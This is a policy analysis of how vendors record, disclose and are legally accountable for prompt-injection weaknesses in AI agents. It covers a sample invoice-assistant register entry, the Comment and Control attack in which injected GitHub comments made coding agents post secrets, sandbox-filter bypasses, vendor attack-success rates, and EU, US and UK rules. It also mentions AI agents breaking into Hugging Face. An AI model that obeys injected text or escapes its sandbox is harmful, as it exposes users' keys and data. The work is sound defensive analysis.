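| Identifier | INV-2026-014, version 2 |
| Related record | CVE-1900-0014, for the missing check on email recipients |
| Weakness | Indirect prompt injection through invoices; closest category CWE-1427 |
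| Affected system | Invoice Assistant, hosted service, all customers |
| Configuration tested | Model release of 3 November 2026; incoming-text filter 4.1; email tool on |
| Attacker's access | Can send an invoice; cannot see the assistant's reply |
| Possible harm | Theft of the customer's supplier list, with no action by the user |
| Test method | One fixed attack text, 50 separate runs; not an adaptive attack |
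| Result before mitigation | List sent in 6 of 50 runs (12%) |
| Result after mitigation | Model tried to send the list in 5 of 50 runs; the recipient check blocked all 5 |
| Status | Affected, partly mitigated; no complete fix available |
| Customer action | Keep the approved recipient list short; switch off email if not needed |
| Evidence | Attack text withheld; fingerprint of the archive published |
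| Risk owner | Head of product |
| Tested and next due | 20 November 2026; 20 February 2027, or sooner if the model or tools change |
| History | Version 1: report confirmed. Version 2: recipient check added |

The entry reports how often the model tried to obey the attacker after the mitigation and how many lists were stolen. The model still tried in 10% of the runs, but the company's conventional code blocked every email to an unapproved address, so no lists were stolen. If the entry gave only the number of thefts, a reader could conclude that the model had become resistant, when a new tool without a similar check could be just as exposed as the old email tool. The entry includes the number of thefts so that customers know the check worked.

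The company should not treat the drop from 6 to 5 as evidence of progress either, because with only 50 runs, the original 12% is consistent with a true rate from about 5% to 24%.

The CVE number covers only the missing recipient check, which engineers could repair. The company can mark that record as fixed while its own entry remains open. If the CVE record covered the whole problem, the company would have to keep it open indefinitely or close it and imply that the whole problem was gone.

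### Separate records or a broader CVE list

Supporters of separate AI records can argue that susceptibility to prompt injection is a rate that varies with the test and the model release, whereas a CVE record describes a vulnerability that a version either has or lacks. An AI register can store repeated measurements of that rate. If an authority kept adding them to CVE records, the updates would create work for thousands of organisations that had nothing new to install.

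The main drawback of separate records is that fewer people will see them. Security teams already use CVE numbers, and CISA's catalogue only includes vulnerabilities that have them. More registers also mean that one vulnerability can end up with several names, which is the problem CVE exists to solve. The Gemini CLI bug has both a CVE number and a Snyk identifier, and a customer who finds both may not realise that they refer to the same bug. A vendor could also keep embarrassing reports out of the CVE list by sending them to a little-known AI register.

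Extending CVE would avoid some of this. Its rules already allow records for vulnerabilities without a fix, and its format has optional fields. The CVE Board has discussed a trial in which suppliers add their own product's status to an existing record about another supplier's component. In principle, the invoice company could state in the same way how a recorded weakness in its AI provider's model affects its assistant. But the trial concerns ordinary components, and the model would first need its own record. NVIDIA and others oppose creating such records. Some participants in the July forum also asked for stability because they had few resources to adapt to changes.

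It is better to use both CVE and a register such as AVID, each for what it can describe. An authority should issue a CVE number whenever injected text lets an attacker cross a security boundary in a particular product, even if the vendor has no fix. Measurements of a model's general susceptibility to injected text belong in AVID or a similar register. A report that shows harm in a named product should always go to a CVE numbering authority, so that vendors cannot use the other register to avoid a CVE. The authority can link the two records by listing the measurement among the CVE record's public references, which requires no change to the CVE format.

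## Telling customers and users what remains unfixed

The invoice company's register entry helps people who know where to find it. Most customers will never look for it, so the company also has to describe the weakness in documents they already read. Developers have three such documents, and people read each at a different time.

| Document | Main readers | What it should contain about an open weakness |
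|---|---|---|
| System card | Buyers, security reviewers and researchers comparing models | Attack success rates by surface, with the attacker, number of tries and safeguards |
| Product documentation | Engineers and administrators setting the product up | Which inputs are unsafe, what the default settings allow and which settings limit the damage |
| Advisory | Customers already running the product | Who is exposed, what an attacker can do, what the vendor changed, what remains and what to do now |

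An engineer who set up an agent in October has little reason to reread its documentation in December, but a new advisory can still reach that engineer through a scanner or a mailing list. A vendor that learns of a serious weakness after release therefore needs to publish an advisory even if it has already corrected the documentation.

### The Comment and Control case

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published an attack that had made three vendors' coding agents leak secrets. He had worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks proposed code for vulnerabilities; Google's Gemini CLI Action, which handles routine coding tasks; and GitHub's Copilot Agent. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, is a site where developers store code and discuss changes to it. It can start an agent automatically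 when someone opens a pull request (a proposed change to the code) or posts a comment.

The attacks all worked the same way. The agent had to read titles and comments to do its job, and the project's owners had given it access to keys and passwords. An attacker wrote instructions into a title or comment. The agent followed them, collected the keys and posted them on GitHub, where the attacker could read them. The name "Comment and Control" is a play on "command and control", the channel through which attackers direct hijacked computers.

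The attacker's own post could trigger the attack on the Anthropic and Google agents. The attack on Copilot required a developer to assign the task to the agent, but GitHub's page did not display the malicious instructions, so the developer saw only a harmless request. Guan also got past all three extra protections GitHub had put around Copilot.

All three vendors paid for the reports. The exact dates below come from Black & White Path's *Prompt Injection Threat*, a republished summary of Guan's work. The information on the payments and changes comes from Guan and SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*.

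| Vendor | Reported | Paid | Amount | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 17 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | $100 | Blocked one command and updated the documentation |
| Google | 29 October 2025 | 20 January 2026 | $1,337 | Added protective instructions to the agent's prompt |
| GitHub | 8 February 2026 | 4 March 2026 | $500 | Told Guan it was exploring tighter limits on access to the keys |

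According to The Next Web, Anthropic asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub access tokens, and raised the severity score from 9.3 to 9.4 out of 10 when Guan confirmed that it could. But Guan (2026) writes in *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* that the company also told him the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

GitHub first closed Guan's report, saying that it already knew of the issue, could not reproduce it and saw no significant risk. Guan then showed that Copilot's code contained a filter meant to prevent this kind of theft. GitHub reopened the report and paid him, but called the problem "a previously identified architectural limitation". Black & White Path lists a fix for Copilot on the day of the payment, but the reply Guan quotes mentions only further work.

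None of these responses removed the weakness. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google's agent still had the same tools after the change, and that the attack on Anthropic's tool would still work in principle with different text. He had not tried a full bypass of Anthropic's fix, so the second claim is a judgement about the design. It is plausible because an attacker who finds one command blocked can look for another that reaches the same information.

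When Guan published on 15 April 2026, none of the three vendors had issued a CVE record or an advisory. Three days later they still had not, according to the VentureBeat article *Three AI coding agents leaked secrets through a single prompt injection*. Google did not respond to VentureBeat's request for comment.

The same article states that no coding-agent prompt injection had ever received a CVE number, which is wrong. Willison's *The Summer of Johann* lists one for a prompt injection flaw in GitHub Copilot that a researcher described in August 2025. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes an ordinary flaw in Claude Code's isolation that also received a CVE number. Both vendors' products had therefore been through the normal process, and the CVE rules did not require a complete fix first.

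### Whether the documentation warning was enough

In the description accompanying the code for its *Claude Code Security Reviewer*, Anthropic warns that the tool is "not hardened against prompt injection attacks" and that customers should use it only on pull requests they trust. Anthropic recommends a GitHub setting that requires a project maintainer to approve each outside contributor's pull request before any automated program runs on it.

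This is good advice for someone installing the tool, because it covers the weakness, the dangerous input and a setting that helps. Anthropic's example configuration also gives some protection, because GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets when a pull request comes from an outsider's copy of the code. The most exposed projects had overridden that default, often so that an agent could review strangers' work, a use Anthropic advises against. VentureBeat describes the tool as designed for trusted contributions and says customers who open it to others accept the extra risk.

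However, customers can only accept a risk they know about. Anthropic updated the security section of its documentation after Guan's report, so people who had already installed the tool would have had to reread it to see the warning. The warning would have told them that the tool was not hardened, but not that a researcher had used it to steal keys or that Anthropic rated the problem 9.4. It also doesn't advise customers to replace keys that the tool might already have exposed.

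A maintainer who has to approve a task may notice a strange command in a title, but the Copilot attack shows that an attacker can hide instructions from the approver. Customers who rely on the approval setting therefore also need to limit the secrets and tools the agent can reach.

Customers with older copies of the tool were worse off. Anthropic had published no numbered releases, so they couldn't use a version number to check whether their copy included the fix. Customers who had copied Anthropic's example configuration received the November change automatically, because it fetches the latest code each time. Those who had set up the tool to use a particular copy of the code, a common precaution against unexpected changes, did not receive it. They could have found the change in the project's public history, but nobody had given them a reason to look there.

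Guan published 141 days after Anthropic's fix. StepSecurity's *anthropics/claude-code-security-review* counts 126 open-source projects that use the tool, and private projects would add to that number. Many of them were probably safe because they reviewed only their own team's work, but an advisory would have let each one check whether it was affected.

The warning was therefore adequate for new customers but not for existing ones. Anthropic could have told customers to restrict the tool to trusted contributors and replace exposed keys without describing how the attack worked. This would have addressed the objection a vendor might raise, that an advisory would draw attackers to a weakness the vendor could not fully fix.

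### Fixes that customers did not hear about

Claude Code has version numbers, but some of its users also missed news of a serious security flaw. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* describes two flaws in the filter that controls which internet addresses the agent can contact. In the first, a setting meant to block all outgoing traffic allowed all of it. Anthropic fixed this on 26 November 2025, but the CVE record named only an underlying software library, and Guan argued that most Claude Code users had never heard of that library. A team using that setting would not have known that its filter had been off for five weeks.

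Guan found the second flaw, which had let attackers disguise a forbidden address as an allowed one since October 2025. Anthropic gave it no CVE number and left it out of the release notes. The company replied that it had found the flaw itself, recorded the fix in public code on 27 March 2026 and shipped it four days later, before Guan's report on 3 April. That is a fair reason to close his report as a duplicate, but it does not help customers decide whether an agent leaked data during the previous five months, because few of them read every change to a library's code. Thailand's computer emergency response team (ThaiCERT) later told users to update, in *Anthropic Patches Claude Code Vulnerability That Could Bypass Sandbox Restrictions*.

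Microsoft gave a more useful account of a flaw it found in another Anthropic tool, the Claude Code GitHub Action. Anthropic had isolated the agent's command line from the project's secrets, but the agent could still read them with its file-reading tool. Microsoft published the date of its report (29 April 2026), the date of the fix (5 May) and the fixed version (2.1.128). It also advised customers not to combine all three of untrusted input, secrets and the power to act or communicate in one agent. Microsoft's post explained the attack in more detail than a customer needs, but a reader could learn from it whether to update and what to change afterwards.

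By August, vendors were handling similar findings more openly. *Black Hat 2026* (Underhill, 2026) reports on the security company Novee's research into coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Anthropic released several patches and assigned a CVE number. Google gave its flaw the maximum severity score and changed which inputs its agent trusts when it runs unattended. OpenAI separated the stages of its automated process and documented that an instruction file for its agent, Codex, could contain an attacker's text. The researchers warned that customers with setups like OpenAI's old one might still be vulnerable. Those customers would need to read the new documentation to find out, much as Anthropic's customers had to in November.

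### What developers publish about their models

Buyers have trouble comparing models because developers report different things. VentureBeat compared the prompt injection results that four developers had published by late spring 2026.

| Developer and product | Surfaces | Attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.8 | Tool use, coding, screen and browser | Adaptive attacker and professional red-teamers | Success rates for each surface, including 31.5% of browser attempts without safeguards |
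| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Connectors | Known attacks | Robustness score of 0.963 |
| Google, Gemini 3 | None reported | None reported | A claim of increased resistance, with no rate |
| Meta, LlamaFirewall | Simulated agent tasks | AgentDojo, a public benchmark | 17.6% without defences, 1.75% with them |

Anthropic also reported how success rates changed with repeated tries on most surfaces, and acknowledged that Opus 4.8 did worse than its predecessor in coding. Meta's figures cover a set of safeguards that developers can add to a model, so a buyer could not use them to work out how often a particular Meta product fails. Google called Gemini 3 its most secure model yet, according to an earlier VentureBeat article, and reported improvements relative to older models. A buyer cannot estimate risk from a relative improvement without knowing the starting rate.

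OpenAI published more with GPT-5.6, including results for direct injections and for indirect attacks through developer tools and web pages. Some of the public figures for newer Google and Meta models, including their results on Gray Swan's benchmark, come from Anthropic, a competitor. Those figures are useful, but a buyer would have more reason to trust them if Google and Meta had published their own or an independent tester had released all the results together.

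### Why the scores cannot be put side by side

OpenAI's robustness score fell from 0.998 for GPT-5.4 to 0.963 for GPT-5.5. If the score is the share of attacks that the model resisted, failures rose from 0.2% to 3.7%, or about eighteenfold. A reader could easily miss this because large changes in the failure rate look minor when the score is near 1.

GPT-5.5's 3.7% and the 31.5% for Opus 4.8 in the browser come from different tests, so they don't show that Opus 4.8 is more than eight times as easy to hijack. Anthropic's red-teamers wrote attacks for web pages and had ten tries in each environment, whereas OpenAI replayed known attacks through connectors. Comparing the two models would require running both on the same test.

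Gray Swan's benchmark tested both models and ranked them in the opposite order. An attacker with 15 tries succeeded nearly four times as often against GPT-5.5 as against Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that result and works closely with Gray Swan, so it does not settle which model is safer, but it shows that subtracting one developer's score from 1 and comparing the result with another developer's rate can put the models in the wrong order.

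Scores on known attacks can also rise very quickly. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), the connector score for its faster model rises from 0.561 for GPT-5.1 Instant to 0.992 for GPT-5.2 Instant, then barely changes in the next two versions. So failures on that test fell from 44% to under 1% in a single release. Training on similar attacks could explain such a jump, and the model might still be vulnerable to new ones, as were the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested.

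A published rate may also describe a different product from the one a customer is buying. VentureBeat points out that the safeguards behind Anthropic's low browser rates come with its own products, such as Claude in Chrome. A company that builds a browser agent directly on the model doesn't get those safeguards, so the rate without them is a better guide for that company.

### The incentive to stay quiet

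Anthropic published the highest prompt injection figures in spring 2026 because it ran harder tests and released the results. A hurried buyer could conclude that Claude was the riskiest choice, while Google had published no rate that anyone could hold against it. A developer who sees this may choose an easier test or make a vaguer claim.

Vendors have a similar incentive not to issue advisories. A vendor that issues one for a weakness all its competitors share may appear to be the only company with the problem. It would attract less attention by paying a researcher $100 and editing a documentation page instead.

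Openness can also benefit developers. VentureBeat treated Anthropic's 31.5% as a reason to trust the company's reporting, and Anthropic later received favourable coverage when its browser rate fell to zero. But if developers expect praise only for good numbers, they will publish more when they are doing well, leaving customers with the least information about the weakest products. No public data show how either effect changes sales.

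Buyers can weaken the incentive by treating a missing result as a bad sign. VentureBeat advises them to regard any surface without a published rate as untested. It also suggests asking vendors for rates with and without safeguards, a description of the attacker, and written confirmation of which rate applies to the buyer's setup. This works for a large company with several suppliers to choose from, but a small business that accepts standard terms has no such leverage and needs someone else to collect the answers.

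A common test set would make the answers comparable, as long as the organiser keeps adding new attacks and hides some of them. Gray Swan's benchmark made such a comparison possible for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Outside testing makes it harder for a developer to choose a test that makes its model look good. It helps most when the tester publishes results for every major model, because a developer that commissions its own test can keep a bad result private.

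Required fields are the easiest remedy. If every system card had to list the surface, the attacker, the number of tries, the safeguards and the result, readers would see which ones a developer had left blank. They would also make it harder to drop a measure without comment. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic stopped reporting direct prompt injection on the grounds that indirect attacks matter more to businesses. VentureBeat found the reasoning sound but noted that the change made it harder to compare results between years. If the field were required, a developer could leave it empty and explain why.

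A form alone would still let each developer report the result of an easy test. The best arrangement is a required form that includes at least one result from a shared, regularly updated test that an outsider runs. Customers could write this into contracts now, even if no law requires it.

### A minimum notice

A notice about an unfixed weakness should let customers tell whether they are exposed, reduce their risk and check for past harm. The example below is invented, but it uses only facts that Anthropic had, or could have checked, when it changed its code review tool on 25 November 2025. It contains nothing an attacker could copy.

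| Item | Text of the notice |
|---|---|
| Product | Claude Code Security Review. All copies from before 25 November 2025 are affected, and newer copies remain partly exposed. |
| Who is exposed | Projects where the tool reads pull requests from people outside the team and can also reach secrets. |
| Possible harm | An attacker can make the tool publish keys and access tokens. We rate this 9.4 out of 10. |
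| Evidence | A researcher demonstrated the attack and we confirmed it. We have not measured how often it succeeds. |
| What we changed | We blocked one command that the demonstration used. |
| What remains | The tool can still follow instructions hidden in a pull request. We have no complete fix. |
| What to do today | Get the latest code. Require approval before the tool runs on outsiders' work. Remove any secret or tool that a code review does not need. |
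| Past exposure | If the tool has reviewed outsiders' work while it could reach secrets, replace them. Search its comments and logs for leaked keys. |
| Next update | 25 February 2026, or sooner if we learn of an attack on a customer. |

Anthropic would have needed to send this as an advisory, link to it from the documentation and update both on the promised date.

People who use an agent but don't manage it need a shorter message, shown when they make a choice. When Anthropic launched Cowork, an agent that works with files on a user's computer, it advised users to watch for suspicious actions. Willison objected that it was unfair to expect non-programmers to recognise a prompt injection. The invoice company could instead give its customers' staff a specific decision to make. Before an employee connects a mailbox, the screen could read: "Anyone who emails this address may be able to make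 the assistant reveal what it can see. Use a mailbox that receives only invoices."

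## Meeting legal duties

Vendors have so far published most of their warnings and failure rates voluntarily. A few laws require parts of this work, but most of these duties begin when someone exploits a weakness or suffers harm, not when the developer learns of the weakness. The most demanding rules come from the European Union (EU), and many of them do not apply until December 2027 or later.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act covers

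The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for hardware and software products that can connect to a device or network. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also follow rules on how they design products, handle vulnerabilities and inform users. Fines for breaking the main duties can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

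Whether the Act covers an AI system depends largely on where the software runs. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance on this question is not binding, but according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), national authorities will probably treat it as their reference point. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says the guidance places installed apps and browser extensions within the Act but excludes web applications used only through a browser. Anthropic's browser extension and coding agent would therefore fall under the Act, but the invoice assistant would not if customers use it only on the company's website.

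The answer changes if the invoice company also sells a phone app that sends invoices to its servers. The Act covers remote processing if the manufacturer is responsible for its design and the product needs it for one of its functions, so the servers would count as part of the app. A language model rented from another company is a harder case, because the Act excludes cloud services developed outside the manufacturer's responsibility. The invoice company would still have to consider what a hijacked model could do through its app.

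Hosted services outside the Act have other duties. An EU directive on network security applies to medium-sized and larger cloud providers. EU data protection law requires anyone who handles personal data to secure it in proportion to the risk. It also generally gives the responsible company 72 hours to notify the authorities after it learns of a leak.

Browsers face stricter checks because the Act lists them as "important" products. The maker of a browser with a built-in agent, such as Atlas, can generally assess its own product only by following a harmonised standard, a technical standard the EU has formally recognised for this purpose. The EU had recognised none under the Act as of 27 July 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu. Without one, an outside body would have to judge whether the browser's remaining exposure to prompt injection is acceptable.

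A developer may release unfinished software that breaks the rules, but only for as long as testing requires and with a visible notice that it does not comply. A three-month pilot with a few volunteers could qualify, but an agent that stays in "beta" for years while customers rely on it at work probably would not.

### Is prompt injection a "known exploitable vulnerability"?

From December 2027, products that manufacturers place on the market must be "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. It is exploitable if an adversary could use it effectively "under practical operational conditions". A vulnerability can be known to the manufacturer even if there is no public record of it. Sorena's *FAQ item index*, an unofficial summary of the Commission's advice, lists a researcher's private report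 and the manufacturer's own tests as possible sources of this knowledge.

Prompt injection seems to fit these definitions. Language models are susceptible to it, researchers have used it to steal data from products on sale, and developers publish their own failure rates. The definitions contain no exception for weaknesses that nobody can fix and no minimum success rate for attacks. On this reading, a manufacturer could not lawfully sell any agent that reads strangers' text and can do something harmful with it.

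The first argument against is that the Act's ban applies "on the basis of the cybersecurity risk assessment" and "where applicable", which leaves room to judge each product by its use and its protections. An attacker who hijacks a model but cannot reach any data or tool has not used the weakness effectively. A manufacturer could also argue that general susceptibility to injected text resembles people's susceptibility to scams, which nobody records as a vulnerability in an email program. This argument is weaker because the model, unlike the user, is part of the product.

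Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the July guidance, supports a position between these two. Manufacturers cannot eliminate all risk, but they may sell a product only if they have dealt with the remaining risk well enough to meet the Act's requirements. They must measure that risk against the legal threshold, not their own tolerance or costs, so a manager's signed risk acceptance would not make a product lawful. If the available protections are not enough, manufacturers may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose.

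The most workable reading of the Act is that a demonstrated way for injected text to cause real harm in a particular product is a known exploitable vulnerability, while the model's general susceptibility is a risk the manufacturer must control. No court has yet ruled on this question. The table applies this reading to four products, assuming that each falls under the Act.

| Product | What an attacker can do | Likely answer |
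|---|---|---|
| Invoice app that can email anyone | Steal the supplier list in 12% of attempts | Known exploitable vulnerability |
| The same app with a tested check on recipients | Hijack the model, but not send the list out | No longer exploitable by that route |
| Summariser with no tools | Falsify a summary | Depends on the decisions people base on it |
| Browser agent that resisted every attack in a strong test | Nothing that the test revealed | Probably not "known" at release, unless another test succeeded |

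Under this reading, manufacturers can sell products built on models that follow injected instructions, but they can't use the lack of a complete fix as an excuse for leaving out a protection that works. The Act would give the invoice company a strong reason to restrict outgoing email before selling the app.

### Weaknesses found after release

The ban applies when a manufacturer places a product on the market. The European Union also requires manufacturers to document weaknesses found later and to "address and remediate" them without delay, in relation to the risks they pose. Manufacturers must also test their products regularly. Orrick notes that repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough, so testing against a fixed list of old injection attacks would be a poor way to comply.

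The duty to publish is narrower. Manufacturers must disclose information about "fixed vulnerabilities" once a security update is available, so the duty never begins if no update fixes the weakness. Another provision partly fills this gap by requiring a product's instructions to describe any known or foreseeable circumstance that may lead to a significant cybersecurity risk. The Act reserves that term for risks with a high likelihood of a severe incident, so a manufacturer might argue that a rare hijacking does not qualify.

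A manufacturer that knows, or has reason to believe, that its product does not meet the Act's requirements must correct, withdraw or recall it. A manufacturer can often respond to prompt injection by restricting a tool or switching off a feature, so withdrawal is unlikely to be the usual response.

The Act may also treat an updated product as a new one if the update alters its purpose or adds risks not foreseen in the first assessment. Addleshaw Goddard gives new external interfaces and altered data flows as examples. A vendor that connects an existing agent to customers' mailboxes might therefore have to show again that the agent has no known exploitable vulnerabilities.

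### Reporting an attack under the Act

The reporting duty that began in September covers any "actively exploited vulnerability". A weakness meets this test once reliable evidence shows that an attacker has used it against a system whose owner had not agreed to the intrusion. Manufacturers report through a shared platform to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. They have three deadlines:

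1. Within 24 hours of becoming aware of the exploitation, they send an early warning.
2. Within 72 hours, they describe the product, the general nature of the attack, the protections they have added and the steps users can take.
3. Within 14 days after a corrective or mitigating measure becomes available, they send a final report.

They must also inform affected users. A mitigation is enough to start the 14-day period, so the rule can apply to a weakness that has no complete fix. If attackers had exploited the invoice app, its maker would have to submit the final report within two weeks of adding the recipient check, even though the model still followed injected text. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the second notification.

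ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that a manufacturer must report exploitation it learns of after 11 September 2026, even if it already knew of the vulnerability. But the manufacturer need not report a vulnerability if it knew before that date that attackers were exploiting it. The reporting duty also covers products sold before the Act's other rules apply.

That exception raises a problem for prompt injection, because the Act does not specify what counts as one vulnerability. If all prompt injection in a product were a single vulnerability, a vendor that knew of one malicious use in August 2026 could claim it never had to report another. If each attack text were a separate vulnerability, the vendor might have to file thousands of reports. A sensible unit is the route, meaning the combination of surface, tool and harm. Theft of a supplier list through an invoice would then count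 as one vulnerability, regardless of how many wordings achieved it.

Hijackings are also hard to detect. They can go unseen, and the existence of a malicious web page does not show that it hijacked any particular product. According to cyberresilienceact.eu, a manufacturer becomes aware when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty. The reporting platform does not record that moment for exploited vulnerabilities, so manufacturers need their own dated notes.

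The duty does not cover research findings, so Aonan Guan's attack on three coding agents would have required a report only if there was evidence that a malicious actor had also used it. Anyone may report a vulnerability voluntarily under the Act, but ENISA's platform did not yet offer that option in October 2026. When no measure against a vulnerability exists, the Act allows authorities to share the report only with those who need it. This protects users from copycat attacks, but other vendors whose products have the same weakness may not receive the report.

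### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies most of its detailed duties to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities. Security measures must suit the circumstances and risks, so the article does not require a complete fix. Its general wording covers prompt injection, though it does not mention the term.

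Other articles address unfixed weaknesses more directly. They require providers to reduce risks until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable, and to tell customers about known circumstances that could affect the system's security. A provider that has reason to think its system does not comply must correct, disable, withdraw or recall it. These duties depend on what the provider knows and apply even if nobody has been harmed.

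The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the AI Act, postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. An ordinary invoice assistant would probably never be high-risk. If a product falls under both Acts, meeting the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, provided the manufacturer's formal declaration demonstrates this.

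Since August 2025, providers of the most capable general models have had to test them with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce risks that could spread widely across the EU, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. The duty to assess and reduce EU-wide risks could cover prompt injection if one model ran a very large number of agents with access to important systems, but it would not cover a weakness in one company's invoice software.

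A "serious incident" involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The theft of personal data might qualify as a breach of fundamental rights rules, but a high failure rate in a test would not qualify. Providers of high-risk systems must usually report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidance on this reporting among the Commission's plans for 2026.

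### California and the federal proposals

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

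- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

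A catastrophic risk means, broadly, that a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single event. An ordinary prompt injection would not meet any of these definitions, even if an attacker used it to steal files from thousands of companies. The fourth kind requires no injury, but it concerns a model that deceives its developer, not one misled by an outsider, as happens in a prompt injection. Large developers must also publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but they need not include how often their models fail to prevent ordinary data theft.

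Congress had passed no comparable federal law by early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals, including Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so a known weakness could affect that decision before anyone exploited it. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Developers could then be liable for what hijacked agents do, if "unintended" includes actions that an attacker intended.

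### Voluntary codes and the shared gap

The clearest rule for a weakness that nobody can fix is in a voluntary code, the United Kingdom's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, published in January 2025. Under the code, a developer that identifies a security threat it cannot resolve should tell the organisations that run the system, which should then tell their users. The message should explain the risk, its possible effects and what people can do about it. ETSI, a European standards body, based its standard EN 304 223 on the code. The standard is also voluntary and is not a harmonised standard under the Cyber Resilience Act, but a contract can require an organisation to follow either document.

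The table shows what would happen if the invoice company found its weakness in a test and nobody had exploited it.

| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | What starts the duty | Effect on the invoice company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | In force | Malicious exploitation or a severe incident | No report |
| Cyber Resilience Act, product rules | From 11 December 2027 | Sale of a product, or knowledge of a vulnerability | Must document and address it, if the Act covers the product |
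| AI Act, high-risk systems | From December 2027 and August 2028 | Sale of a high-risk system, or knowledge that it does not comply | Probably none |
| AI Act, most capable models | In force | Providing such a model, or a serious incident | None, unless it provides the model |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | For reports, a critical safety incident | No report |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Voluntary | Knowledge of a threat the developer cannot resolve | Should tell customers |

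Legislators have reasons to require reports only after an incident. An attack has a date and a victim, while companies and regulators can argue for months over whether a test result is serious. A register of every unfixed weakness would also be a valuable target for attackers, and authorities might not have enough staff to read the reports. But with prompt injection, waiting for an incident means customers discover the weakness by being harmed, and some may never notice.

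A narrower duty would avoid most of these problems. The law could require a developer to notify a response team in confidence, and warn its customers, when it has confirmed a specific vulnerability that could lead to serious harm in a product on sale and cannot fix it within a set period, such as 90 days. Developers would not have to report general susceptibility or minor failures. The UK code already describes the warning to customers, so legislators would mainly need to add a threshold and a deadline.

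### Liability for a documented weakness

A developer with no duty to report a weakness may still have to pay for harm the weakness causes. In a negligence claim, the injured party generally has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that the harm was foreseeable. A dated record of a test in which an attack worked 12% of the time makes foreseeability much easier to prove.

American courts sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947). A party is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. Suppose the invoice company expects 200 malicious invoices a year across all its customers. At a 12% success rate, they would cause 24 thefts. If each theft cost $5,000, the expected loss would be $120,000 a year. The company would struggle to defend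 leaving out a recipient check that cost $10,000 and stopped these thefts. It could cite the lack of a complete fix only against the claim that it should have repaired the model.

Product liability can apply without proof of carelessness. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, including hosted software that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out. Manufacturers have a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but they cannot use it for a weakness in their own test records. Courts can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses.

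However, the directive would not help the invoice company's business customers. It lets individuals claim compensation for injury, damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data they do not use for work. A company that lost its supplier list would have to rely mainly on its contract or on national law. American product liability law varies by state, and courts often leave purely financial losses between businesses to contract law.

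California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI shows how a plaintiff can use what a developer knew against it. The case concerns a July attack in which AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests broke into Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable". *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that the complaint accuses the company of ignoring warning signs. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance law, so a ruling would not directly settle how negligence law treats prompt injection.

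In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit singled it out over a challenge every major AI laboratory had identified. A vendor of AI agents could say the same about prompt injection. That would help to show that nobody had a complete solution, but the vendor would also be conceding that the industry knew of the problem. Common practice also does not settle what counts as reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case about tugboats without radios, an American appeals court held that a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a precaution.

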